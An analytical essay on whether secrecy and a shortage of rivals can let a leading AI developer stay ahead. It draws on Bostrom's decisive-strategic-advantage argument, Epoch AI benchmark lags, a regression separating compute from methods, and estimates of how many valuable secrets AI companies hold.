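# Whether secrecy and a lack of rivals can keep a leading AI developer ahead

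## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and writers on AI strategy disagree about how long any one of them can stay ahead. One view is that a leading developer can stay ahead if few others pursue similar methods and it can keep its own methods secret. A developer's *lead* is its distance from the next developer, measured in months, in points on a benchmark (a standard test of AI systems), or in effective compute, which combines computing power with how well the developer uses it.

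The claim is that if few rivals use similar methods and the leader can keep its own methods secret, its lead will last and, feeling secure, it will behave differently. It might spend more time on safety, or it might press its advantage against other projects.

Secrecy and a lack of rivals depend on each other to protect a lead. Keeping a discovery secret does little good when ten rivals are running much the same experiments, since one of them will probably make the same discovery. Having only one serious rival is little protection if that rival can read the leader's documents. The two conditions are also not necessary, because a developer with far more computing power than anyone else might stay ahead while publishing everything it does.

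### Bostrom's argument about the gap between projects

The idea comes from chapter 5 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), although he does not state it there as a single conditional. He asks whether one AI project could get so far ahead that it could dictate the future. He calls this position a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Whether a project gets one depends on the gap between its capability and everyone else's. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, lists what widens the gap: faster progress, slower diffusion of ideas, and any tendency for a lead to become easier to keep once it is large enough.

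The most important factor in Bostrom's account is the speed of the *takeoff*, his term for the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another begins. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it together and none gets overwhelmingly ahead. For the cases in between, the typical gap between projects matters, so Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies of the twentieth century, from the fission bomb to the missile with several independently targeted warheads. He put the gaps between the leading superpower and its nearest follower at about 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months.

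A developer's lead in capability can grow even if its lead in months stays the same. Bostrom imagines a one-year takeoff in which the leader is six months ahead. Progress is slow for the first nine months, until the system reaches the crossover, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the outside world do together. The leader then takes only three more months to reach strong superintelligence, in month 12. The follower, which started in month 6, reaches the crossover only in month 15. The numbers are invented and the result depends on the late acceleration, though Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that hoarded innovations can widen a lead even under slower progress.

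Bostrom is more guarded about copying and secrecy than the claim drawn from him. He writes that easy imitation makes it harder for a leader to stay ahead, but this difficulty need not increase as the gap grows. A follower too far behind may be unable to use what it sees, because the leader's newer work may depend on a technical platform that the follower lacks. He then suggests that a "sufficiently pre-eminent" leader might be able to stem leaks from its research or sabotage its competitors. On this account, secrecy is partly a result of a large lead as well as a cause of one, so we can't assume that a developer three months ahead could keep its research as secret as one far in front.

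The chapter also supports the condition about similar methods. If two projects follow different approaches and one works better, the other may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the front-runner closely. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's guide, a reader, Larks, objected that a rival with the leader's code could just run it. Another reader pointed out that Bostrom mentions close monitoring but not access to code. A third, DanielFilan, added that a rival might take a while to accept that its own technology would lose, and that the leader's code might suit only the leader's hardware. Larks's objection is a good one if a rival obtains the leader's finished model, but it is much weaker if the rival has only learned how the leader works.

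Bostrom thinks the leading project would be fairly easy to track, since an intelligence agency need only watch the few best-resourced projects and can trace serious researchers through their papers, degrees and conference talks. But a project that set out to be secret could hide behind an ordinary software business, and officials might miss it or refuse to believe what they saw. A government that did notice could nationalise a project on its own territory, or try to steal or destroy one abroad.

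Part of Bostrom's argument is out of date, because he assumed that AI research needed only a personal computer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models grows roughly fivefold a year. A frontier project now needs so much hardware that it is hard to hide, so its existence is easier to detect than Bostrom supposed, though its methods are not.

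Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to KatjaGrace's guide, disputed the chapter's basic premise. He argued that technologies normally spread. A small group with a new technique usually sells or leases it, because the technique earns more at scale, and larger groups then overtake the small one. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. On the same arithmetic, a developer spending $100 billion would need a hundredfold rise. Another participant, diegocaleiro, thought this requirement was too high, since control of a small but well-chosen part of the world, such as its armies, might be enough. Christiano did agree with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage,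 especially if they took most of the world by surprise.

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, finds the same idea under other names in more recent arguments for an American race to advanced AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the developer OpenAI, of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats whether such an advantage is possible in principle as a separate question, and doubts that the United States could get one soon enough to justify the investment. Being much stronger than an opponent is often not enough to impose one's will, as the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq showed. The analogy is loose, because advocates of racing have in mind a far larger technical gap than existed in any of those wars. But it does illustrate the difference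 between a lasting lead and a decisive one, and the claim examined here requires only a lasting lead. A company could stay a year ahead of its competitors for a decade, and sell better products throughout, without ever being able to dominate anybody.

### What a developer can be ahead in

Modern AI systems are largely the product of compute, data and algorithms. *Compute* is the computing power that a developer uses to run experiments and to train and run models. Data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term *algorithmic insight* for a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. Examples include a model's architecture, ways of cleaning training data at scale, further training after the main run, and techniques that make the finished model cheaper to run. A developer's methods consist of insights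 like these. Training produces *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

*Effective compute* is compute times the efficiency of the methods used with it, so a technique that halves the computing power needed for some result doubles effective compute. For language models between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, over twelve months, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues round to a threefold annual gain. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, this raises effective compute about fifteenfold a year. At the average pace of improvement in methods, a rival one year behind in methods and level in everything else would need about three times the leader's compute to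 match its results, which would be expensive but affordable for a rich enough rival.

A thief who copies a weights file can immediately run or adapt a finished model without doing any research, but doesn't get the models the leader trains later. A stolen method doesn't come with a model to run, but it helps with every model the thief trains afterwards. The RAND report gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. An adversary who had obtained the core of this technique before publication could have made any language model it was able to train much more usable.

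The benefit of stealing a training recipe depends on the thief. The recipe is hard to use without enough compute, data and engineering talent, although a thief who lacks these could sell it to somebody better equipped. Theft of methods and theft of weights also overlap somewhat, because access to the weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

### Observability, shelf life and the two kinds of secrecy

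Some methods are much easier to keep secret than others, even when nobody steals anything. *Observability* is how much outsiders can infer about a method from the product or other outward signs. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in the model's behaviour, so rivals do not know to look for it. The RAND report treats reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, as the opposite case, because outsiders could easily notice the concept and reverse-engineer it. Rivals that notice an approach may still need a good deal of engineering to reproduce it, but knowing that it works spares them the risk of spending money on an approach that fails. Bostrom makes the same point about inventions in general, that merely showing something is feasible can encourage others to develop it independently.

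*Shelf life* is how long a method stays valuable to its owner. It can end when a better method replaces it or when somebody else discovers it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for anything from weeks to years. Bostrom's chapter gives the example of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Cryptographers in British signals intelligence knew two of its central ideas in the early 1970s, and academics discovered the same ideas independently in 1976 and 1978. Because the British monopoly ended without any theft, even perfect security would not have prolonged it. This is why the claim includes the number of rivals working on similar methods as well as secrecy.

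There are two kinds of secrecy, and they have different effects. *Secrecy of methods* means that rivals do not know how the leader achieves its results, while *secrecy of position* means that they do not know how far ahead or behind the leader is.

A leak at Anthropic in March 2026 illustrates the difference between secrecy of position and secrecy of methods, because it ended the first and left the second more or less intact. The company had left draft material for its website in a publicly searchable data store. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that one draft described an unreleased model called Claude Mythos, whose training was complete. According to the draft, the model scored dramatically higher than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity,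 and was far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities. Competitors therefore learned where Anthropic stood, or at least where it believed it stood. Nolan's account contains almost nothing about how Anthropic got there, except that the model was larger than its predecessors and expensive to run.

A rival can close part of the gap by learning the leader's methods. If it learns only the size of the gap, it gains no new technique, but it may still spend more, cut corners, give up, or try to stop the leader by other means. Bostrom expects public success to draw more effort into the field as other powers scramble to join in, so a leader that guards its methods perfectly but advertises its results could still undermine the condition that rivals be few. A developer could also do the reverse, publishing its techniques while keeping secret how advanced its unreleased models are.

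Judging the claim requires answering several questions in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones. How far ahead is the leader, and how many rivals work on similar methods? How much of the lead rests on secret methods, and how much on compute and other assets that would remain if every secret came out? How soon would rivals find or copy the methods without stealing them, and how well can the leader protect them from theft? Given how fast the methods spread, does the gap grow, hold or shrink, and do rivals give up, keep competing or overtake the leader? The last questions are about conduct. Does a more secure leader take more care? What should it disclose, and what did earlier leaders do with their leads? Does a secret lead make attacks more likely, by the leader or against it?

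## Measuring how far ahead the leader is and counting its rivals

Nobody can measure a developer's lead directly, so analysts estimate it from tests, mostly of models the public can use. Each test covers only a few skills, so analysts often combine many tests into an index. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models from different years on one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

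### Converting index points into weeks

Dividing a gap in points by the yearly rise in the best score converts the gap into time. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. In September 2026 it gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 167 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 165. At 14 points a year, that two-point gap equals about seven weeks. Another Epoch AI estimate, 15 points a year since April 2024, also gives about seven weeks.

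Errors in the scores matter much more. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so new results can shift a model's score even if nobody has retested it. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the same two models 166 and 164. Both scores are a point lower, so the lead is still two points. If only one score had moved by a point, the lead would have been either one point (four weeks) or three points (eleven weeks). If the two had moved a point in opposite directions, it would have been zero or 15 weeks.

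Some revisions are larger than that. In data that Epoch AI published around May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 2.7 points ahead of Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the data of 1 September, the same two models were 7.1 points apart. On the usual conversion, OpenAI's advantage over that model had grown from ten weeks to six months, but only because the estimates had changed. This may be partly because Epoch had enlarged the index in between. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the index now included seven more benchmarks. Epoch's margins of error for the top models are about three points either way, which is more than the leader's whole lead over its nearest rival in September.

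A single number also doesn't show what the leader is good at. Lee found that Astra set a record in mathematics but was three points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A developer that wants AI to speed up its own research may care more about the software score.

Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which makes the models look better than they are. Epoch mentions open-weight models in particular, whose weights anyone can download. A high score also does not guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. A gap of two points may therefore make very little practical difference.

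### Calendar lag and turnover at the top

The alternative is to measure calendar lag, the time between the leader reaching a score and a follower matching it. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with a score of 157.3. OpenAI had passed that score on 5 March with GPT-5.4 Pro, so Moonshot was 19 weeks behind. Kimi K3 scored about five points below the best model in July, and converting that gap into time also gives 19 weeks.

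The two methods don't always give such similar results. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, with an average gap of 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months. The results probably differ because progress comes in jumps. The top score rose by nearly nine points between November 2025 and April 2026, a rate of about 20 a year, and then by less than one point up to the end of August. Where the two methods differ, I would trust the lag measured in calendar time, since it records what happened. But it can only be calculated after a follower has matched one of the leader's old scores, so it always measures an earlier lead.

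Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Developers' own estimates of their lag can be shorter. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the frontier. GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months before V4 Pro, scored slightly higher on Epoch's index, which suggests a longer lag, though the margin of error allows for one of about five months.

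A lead can also be judged by how long it lasts. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Before that, OpenAI's GPT-4 had held it for about a year, and no later model has kept it for much more than three months.

But that count is of models, and OpenAI often replaced its own top model with a newer one. Going by the scores and release dates in Epoch's September data, 17 models took first place between February 2024 and June 2026, but only nine of those changes brought in a different developer. OpenAI had the best released model for about four-fifths of the period, including three runs of six to seven months. So first place has passed between developers a good deal less often than the seven-week figure suggests. OpenAI's lead was sometimes narrow, though. In July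 2025, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came within about half a point of OpenAI's best model.

By early December 2026 it was hard to name a leader. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on the company's own index on 17 November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives Fable 65 points, three more than Astra and five more than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. These points are on a different scale from Epoch's, so the rate of 14 a year does not apply to them. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #195* that Fable and Astra are level on the ECI. Fable's three-point lead also depends on how much effort the user lets the model spend on each task. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* notes that Fable leads only at its maximum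 setting, and that the top models tie at 62 one step lower.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks Astra first on another benchmark. Zvi still called Astra the latest frontier model in *AI #197* in December, so no newer release had settled which model was ahead. Whoever leads among released models is probably ahead by weeks.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

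Ranking AI developers by their released models can be badly misleading. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that developers use their models internally for months before releasing them. They spend some of that time on safety testing, but a developer whose model can do the work of engineers and researchers also has a reason to withhold it, since selling access would give competitors the same help. The article's example is an internal coding assistant that Google trained on its own private data. According to the article, the gap between public and internal models could widen as AI does more of the research, and developers may never release some important systems.

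A lead measured from public models can be wrong because it leaves out how long each developer holds its models back. If the leader's best internal model is *a* weeks ahead of its best public one, and the rival's is *b* weeks ahead of its own, the real lead is the public lead plus *a* minus *b*. The public figure is right if both hold their models back for equally long. But if the public lead is seven weeks and the rival holds its models back two months longer than the leader, the rival is slightly ahead.

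At the end of April 2026, Anthropic's best model in Epoch's data was Claude Opus 4.7, nearly six points, or about five months, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. But leaked drafts showed that Anthropic had finished training Claude Mythos by late March, and it had not released that model to the public. Transformer reported that GPT-5.5 seemed about as capable as Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, though slightly worse. Cyberattacks are only one skill, but on that skill OpenAI did not have a five-month lead.

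Developers have since blurred the line between public and internal models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable with strong safeguards against misuse, while organisations must apply for Mythos. OpenAI likewise offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. Gemini 4 Carbon topped the Artificial Analysis index when Google announced it in October, but Zvi complained in *AI #192* that nobody could use it yet. An outsider who waited for general release would have noticed late that Google had caught up.

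### Who counts as a rival

For this claim, a rival is a developer that uses a similar method, has enough compute to apply it at the frontier, and intends to race. A company that meets only one or two of these conditions may still compete seriously for customers, but it is less likely to take the lead.

The compute requirement excludes more companies than the other conditions do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Efficiency and imitation can narrow such a gap, but the essay concludes that they probably can't close it. It does not rule out an upset, especially after a breakthrough in methods. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* likewise puts the United States' total compute at about ten times China's.

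The table lists the best released model from each of eight developers in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. It also shows how far each model is behind the top one, converted into time at 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best model | ECI score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
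| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

These scores alone are not enough to identify the leader's rivals. Google looked more than four months behind on 1 September, yet it had the top model on the Artificial Analysis index before the end of October. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly count as rivals, since each has held first place on the ECI at some point since 2024.

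I would add xAI and Meta as weaker rivals, because they have the compute but have not turned it into a lead. By Epoch's speculative estimates, xAI used more than seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still performed worse. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek score about as well as xAI and Meta, though Chinese developers generally have much less compute. If they got more, a leader would be unwise to ignore them.

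These developers use broadly similar methods. They all build large language models, and when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, several others followed within months. Epoch AI treats every model since GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as a reasoning model, though this is partly a simplification for its trend line. The developers may still differ in data, architecture and training in ways outsiders can't see. But no leading developer has the protection Bostrom described, of rivals committed to a different approach.

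The leader, whichever company it is, has at least two strong rivals taking similar approaches, or four if xAI and Meta count. That seems inconsistent with the condition that rivals be few. The answer is different if the leader is the United States rather than a company. American developers have produced every top-scoring model since 2023, and their only rivals are a handful of Chinese companies some months behind.

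### Racing a rival that is not racing

Developers' intentions are the hardest part to establish. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese developers may be aiming for cheap, adequate models rather than the most capable ones, and that AI developers "might not even be “racing” toward the same thing at all". It also sees signs of a stronger push towards general AI in China's latest five-year plan, so Chinese developers' aims may be changing.

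The best-known example of this mistake is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the lessons for AI from a Second World War arms race and a Cold War one, recounts how the physicist Leo Szilard and others pressed for the project because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. The fear was reasonable, since German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom. But in June 1942 Germany decided against a full programme. Its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and the armaments industry needed the materials and workers for other things. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American test.

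The essay argues that the scientists' mistake mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade, though that figure is a guess about what would otherwise have happened. The scientists' choice is easier to defend than the outcome suggests, because they could not know what Germany had decided and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe. The case does support the essay's narrower lesson that information about whether a rival is racing is very valuable. Such information was valuable again in the late 1950s, when American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1961. A new estimate in 1961 put the number at four, against about forty American ones. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the error by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

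A rival that hides its progress can also look weaker than it is. American estimates put a Soviet atomic bomb a decade away, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, four years after the war, with a great deal of help from spies inside the Manhattan Project.

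## Separating secret methods from compute and other assets

Secrecy can sustain only the part of a lead that comes from methods rivals lack. A leader that is also ahead because it has more compute would keep that part of its lead even if it published everything it knew.

Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute, and its methods need three times as much compute to get the same result. The two disadvantages multiply, so the rival is behind by a factor of 30 in effective compute. If the leader disclosed all its methods and the rival could use them immediately, the gap would shrink to a factor of 10. RAND's figures imply that effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. At that rate, a factor of 30 is about 15 months of progress and a factor of 10 is about ten months. Secret methods therefore account for about five months of the leader's 15-month lead, and extra compute accounts for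 the other ten.

The same secrets can determine who leads when the rival is better equipped. A rival with as much compute as the leader would be behind by a factor of three because of methods alone, and disclosure would end the lead. One with twice the leader's compute would be behind by a factor of only 1.5, and disclosure would put it ahead.

### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from methods. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They calculated each model's training compute from its size and the amount of text in its training data. Then they fitted this equation:

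ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here *y* is the model's score as a fraction, after a correction for lucky guesses, and β₀ is a constant. The left-hand side converts the score into log-odds, because a gain of a few points is harder to achieve near the top of the scale than in the middle. The other terms divide performance into four parts:

- **Compute.** *c* is training compute, and β is the effect of a tenfold increase in it. The estimate is 0.79, so a model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute.
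- **Shared progress.** δ depends on which of three periods, each of nine to twelve months, the model came out in. It captures improvements in methods across the whole field.
- **The developer.** ν is the same for every model from one developer. Mertens and colleagues call it the company's "secret sauce".
- **The individual model.** ε is whatever remains, including differences between models from the same developer.

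Dividing each effect by β and raising ten to the result converts it into an equivalent multiple of compute. The multiple for shared progress is 7.5, which means a developer using the methods of early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match the scores of late 2024.

At the frontier, compute mattered far more than any other factor. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3. The model term subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 was by Meta's. Compute explained 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's, which Mertens and colleagues round to 80 to 90%.

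Methods mattered much more for small, low-compute models. Among the main developers, the compute needed to score a modest 15% fell fiftyfold, with shared progress and developers' own methods contributing about equally.

The table converts the published developer effects into multiples of the efficiency of small developers, Mertens and colleagues' baseline group.

| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Statistically distinguishable from them? |
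|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 61 | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23 | Yes |
| xAI | 13 | No |
| OpenAI | 10 | No |
| Anthropic | 9 | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | Yes |
| Google | 6 | Yes |
| Meta | 5 | Weakly |
| DeepSeek | 2 | No |

Models from the same developer differ almost as much. After allowing for the developer and the period, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. So a company with excellent methods still produces some inefficient models, perhaps because it is experimenting or has tuned them for a special purpose.

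### Problems with applying the result to a leader

The figure of 80 to 90% is compute's share of the explanation for why the best scores are so high. That share was bound to be large after compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold. The figure does not explain the leader's advantage over its nearest rival, which may have almost as much compute.

The factor of 61 doesn't either, since it compares Nvidia with small developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google are within a factor of about two of one another, which is equivalent to roughly three months of growth in effective compute. Even this is imprecise, because the estimates for three of the four are too uncertain to distinguish them from small developers. The regression also ranks xAI as the most efficient of the four, but Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 models were probably inefficient for their size.

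Besides secret methods, a developer effect also includes engineering skill, good data and access to a stronger model to learn from. A rival would not get any of these by reading a description of the developer's methods.

The compute figures are another weakness. OpenAI and other closed developers rarely publish them, so Mertens and colleagues relied on a website's estimates for 16 models. If the site's estimate for GPT-4.5 were ten times too high, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, still most of the 2.5 rise. When those 16 models are excluded, the best late model is DeepSeek V3 and compute is again the largest contributor. But the published breakdown for that analysis does not add up to its stated total, so its exact shares are unreliable.

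MMLU-Pro is a single benchmark, but a second analysis using hard mathematics problems gave broadly similar results. In that analysis, compute explained 73 to 75% of frontier performance, and shared progress was worth a factor of 11. The spread between a developer's own models rose to a factor of 186, so methods may matter more for specialised skills.

The data end in March 2025 and leave out ten reasoning models, because Mertens and colleagues did not know how much compute those models used while answering. When they included them, they found that frontier progress depended less on compute, although compute was still the largest factor. Nearly all leading models since March 2025 have been reasoning models, so the main result describes an earlier generation of models.

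The biggest problem for studying secrecy is that the regression gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole two and a half years, and a secret may last for much less time than that. If OpenAI had a valuable secret for six months, the regression would average those months with all the others, and some of the advantage would end up in the model term. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that this term includes company innovations that change over time. The spread of 41 may therefore include the effects of some short-lived secrets, but nobody can tell how many.

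### Evidence since March 2025

Later models have weakened the link between training compute and first place. According to summaries in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training on a smaller model. The summaries also report that, at least on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. OpenAI developed the reasoning method in private and led with it, so a secret method contributed to a lead at the frontier.

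A developer's methods can change quickly. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) claims that nine months of work on architecture, training and data let the company match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. This is Meta's own claim, and it relies on extrapolating from a series of small models. If it is right, Meta's efficiency improved in nine months by more than the whole gap between Meta and OpenAI in the regression. Yet Meta's best model was more than seven points behind the leader on Epoch's index in September 2026. Much of what Meta gained may have been knowledge that its rivals already had.

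Compute has not determined the order among the largest developers either. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI may have had slightly more compute than Google DeepMind, Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) was probably fifth. But Anthropic narrowly led OpenAI in Epoch's scores of 1 September 2026, and was only two points behind after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra later that month. Better methods are one explanation, though Anthropic has also been adding compute faster than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

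Some methods are also more useful to developers with more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed or changed one technique at a time in small language models and measured how much extra compute the models then needed. Most of the techniques saved less than half the compute, and the saving was about the same at every scale tested. But the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs, an older type of network, grew as the models got larger. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that the switch to Transformers and a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct.

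This changes the earlier example of a 30-fold gap. Suppose the leader's secret method triples its effective compute but would only double that of a rival working at a tenth of the scale. Disclosure would then reduce the gap from 30 to 15 rather than 10, measured by the compute the old method would need. The size of this effect at the frontier is uncertain. Epoch AI points out that Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments and extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. The same study also found no such effect for the post-2017 techniques it tested. This fits with Mertens and colleagues' finding that the benefit of extra compute did not change significantly between 2022 and 2025.

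The threefold disadvantage in the example is uncertain too. Ho's best guess is that better methods and data together cut the compute needed for a given result about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to fiftyfold. At a tenfold rate, a rival would need three times the leader's compute once its methods were just under six months out of date.

### Whether a poorer rival can make up a tenfold gap

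In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho doubts that a developer could make up a tenfold gap in compute by being more efficient, because efficiency narrows the gap only if it helps that developer more than a rival with more compute. If both adopt the same technique and benefit equally, the gap remains tenfold.

The poorer developer could try to invent better methods. A shortage of compute gives it a reason to take risks on ideas that might save a lot of compute, and DeepSeek has produced several notable techniques. But most of a developer's research compute goes on experiments, and a richer developer can run more of them. Reasoning models and the laws that relate performance to compute both came from developers with plenty of compute. A richer developer can also pay researchers more. Ho estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000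 at DeepSeek.

Copying the leader's methods costs less than inventing them, but richer developers copy too, and they can read whatever poorer ones publish. A rival that understood a new method on the day of release would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying has evidently not eliminated their research costs.

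Ho thinks distillation (training on the leader's outputs) helps poorer developers most and might shrink the gap severalfold without closing it.

Ho's argument is persuasive about the average case, since each method of catching up has an obvious limit. It is weaker about exceptions, such as another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models, and he admits that his evidence is thin. The compute gap could also change, although he doubts that it will narrow much in the next two or three years. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. The Huawei figures cover only one site, but OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

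A leader with ten times its rival's compute therefore has less need of secrecy, because it would probably stay ahead even if its methods leaked, at least until the rival got more compute. Ho's argument is much less reassuring for OpenAI and Anthropic when they compare themselves with each other, because neither has anywhere near ten times the other's compute.

### How many important secrets developers have

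Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubt that developers have many valuable secrets. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders estimate that inside access is worth about as much to a well-connected outsider as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Buck also asked staff at AI companies, and their median answer was similar. He does not think these companies have "that much secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones despite having less compute and worse data.

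They do list some important past secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic knew the best way to divide compute between model size and training data before Google DeepMind published it. OpenAI also kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew the technique, which suggests that a developer may not know which of its methods are secret. He thinks these secrets are fairly public by now and suspects that developers currently have fewer like them.

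The estimate of 2.5 months is easy to over-interpret because Buck was judging how useful the information would be for making AI safe. A trick that halves training costs may be useless for that purpose but worth billions to a competitor. He and Anders also acknowledge in a footnote a gap in his evidence from open-weight models. The developers of these models have probably trained them heavily on the outputs of closed models, so the models may score nearly as well as closed ones even if their developers are much further behind in methods.

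One reader of *How useful is the information* believed that developers had kept many trade secrets from public research, and that more information passes between the leading companies than from them to open-weight developers. The reader was unsure how this fit with the small gap in scores, and suggested that distillation might matter more than Buck allowed, open-weight models might be worse than they look, or the secrets might not be very valuable. Another reader agreed with Buck about secrets, and attributed the closed models' advantage to compute and to less training on test questions.

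Buck and the first reader disagree partly about how much is widely known among the leading companies but hidden from the public. Buck thinks there has been little such knowledge, while the first reader thinks there is a good deal. If Buck is right, there is less to protect. If the reader is right, secrecy protects the leading companies as a group against outsiders but does little to protect any one of them from the others, because the leader's closest competitors would already have many of its methods.

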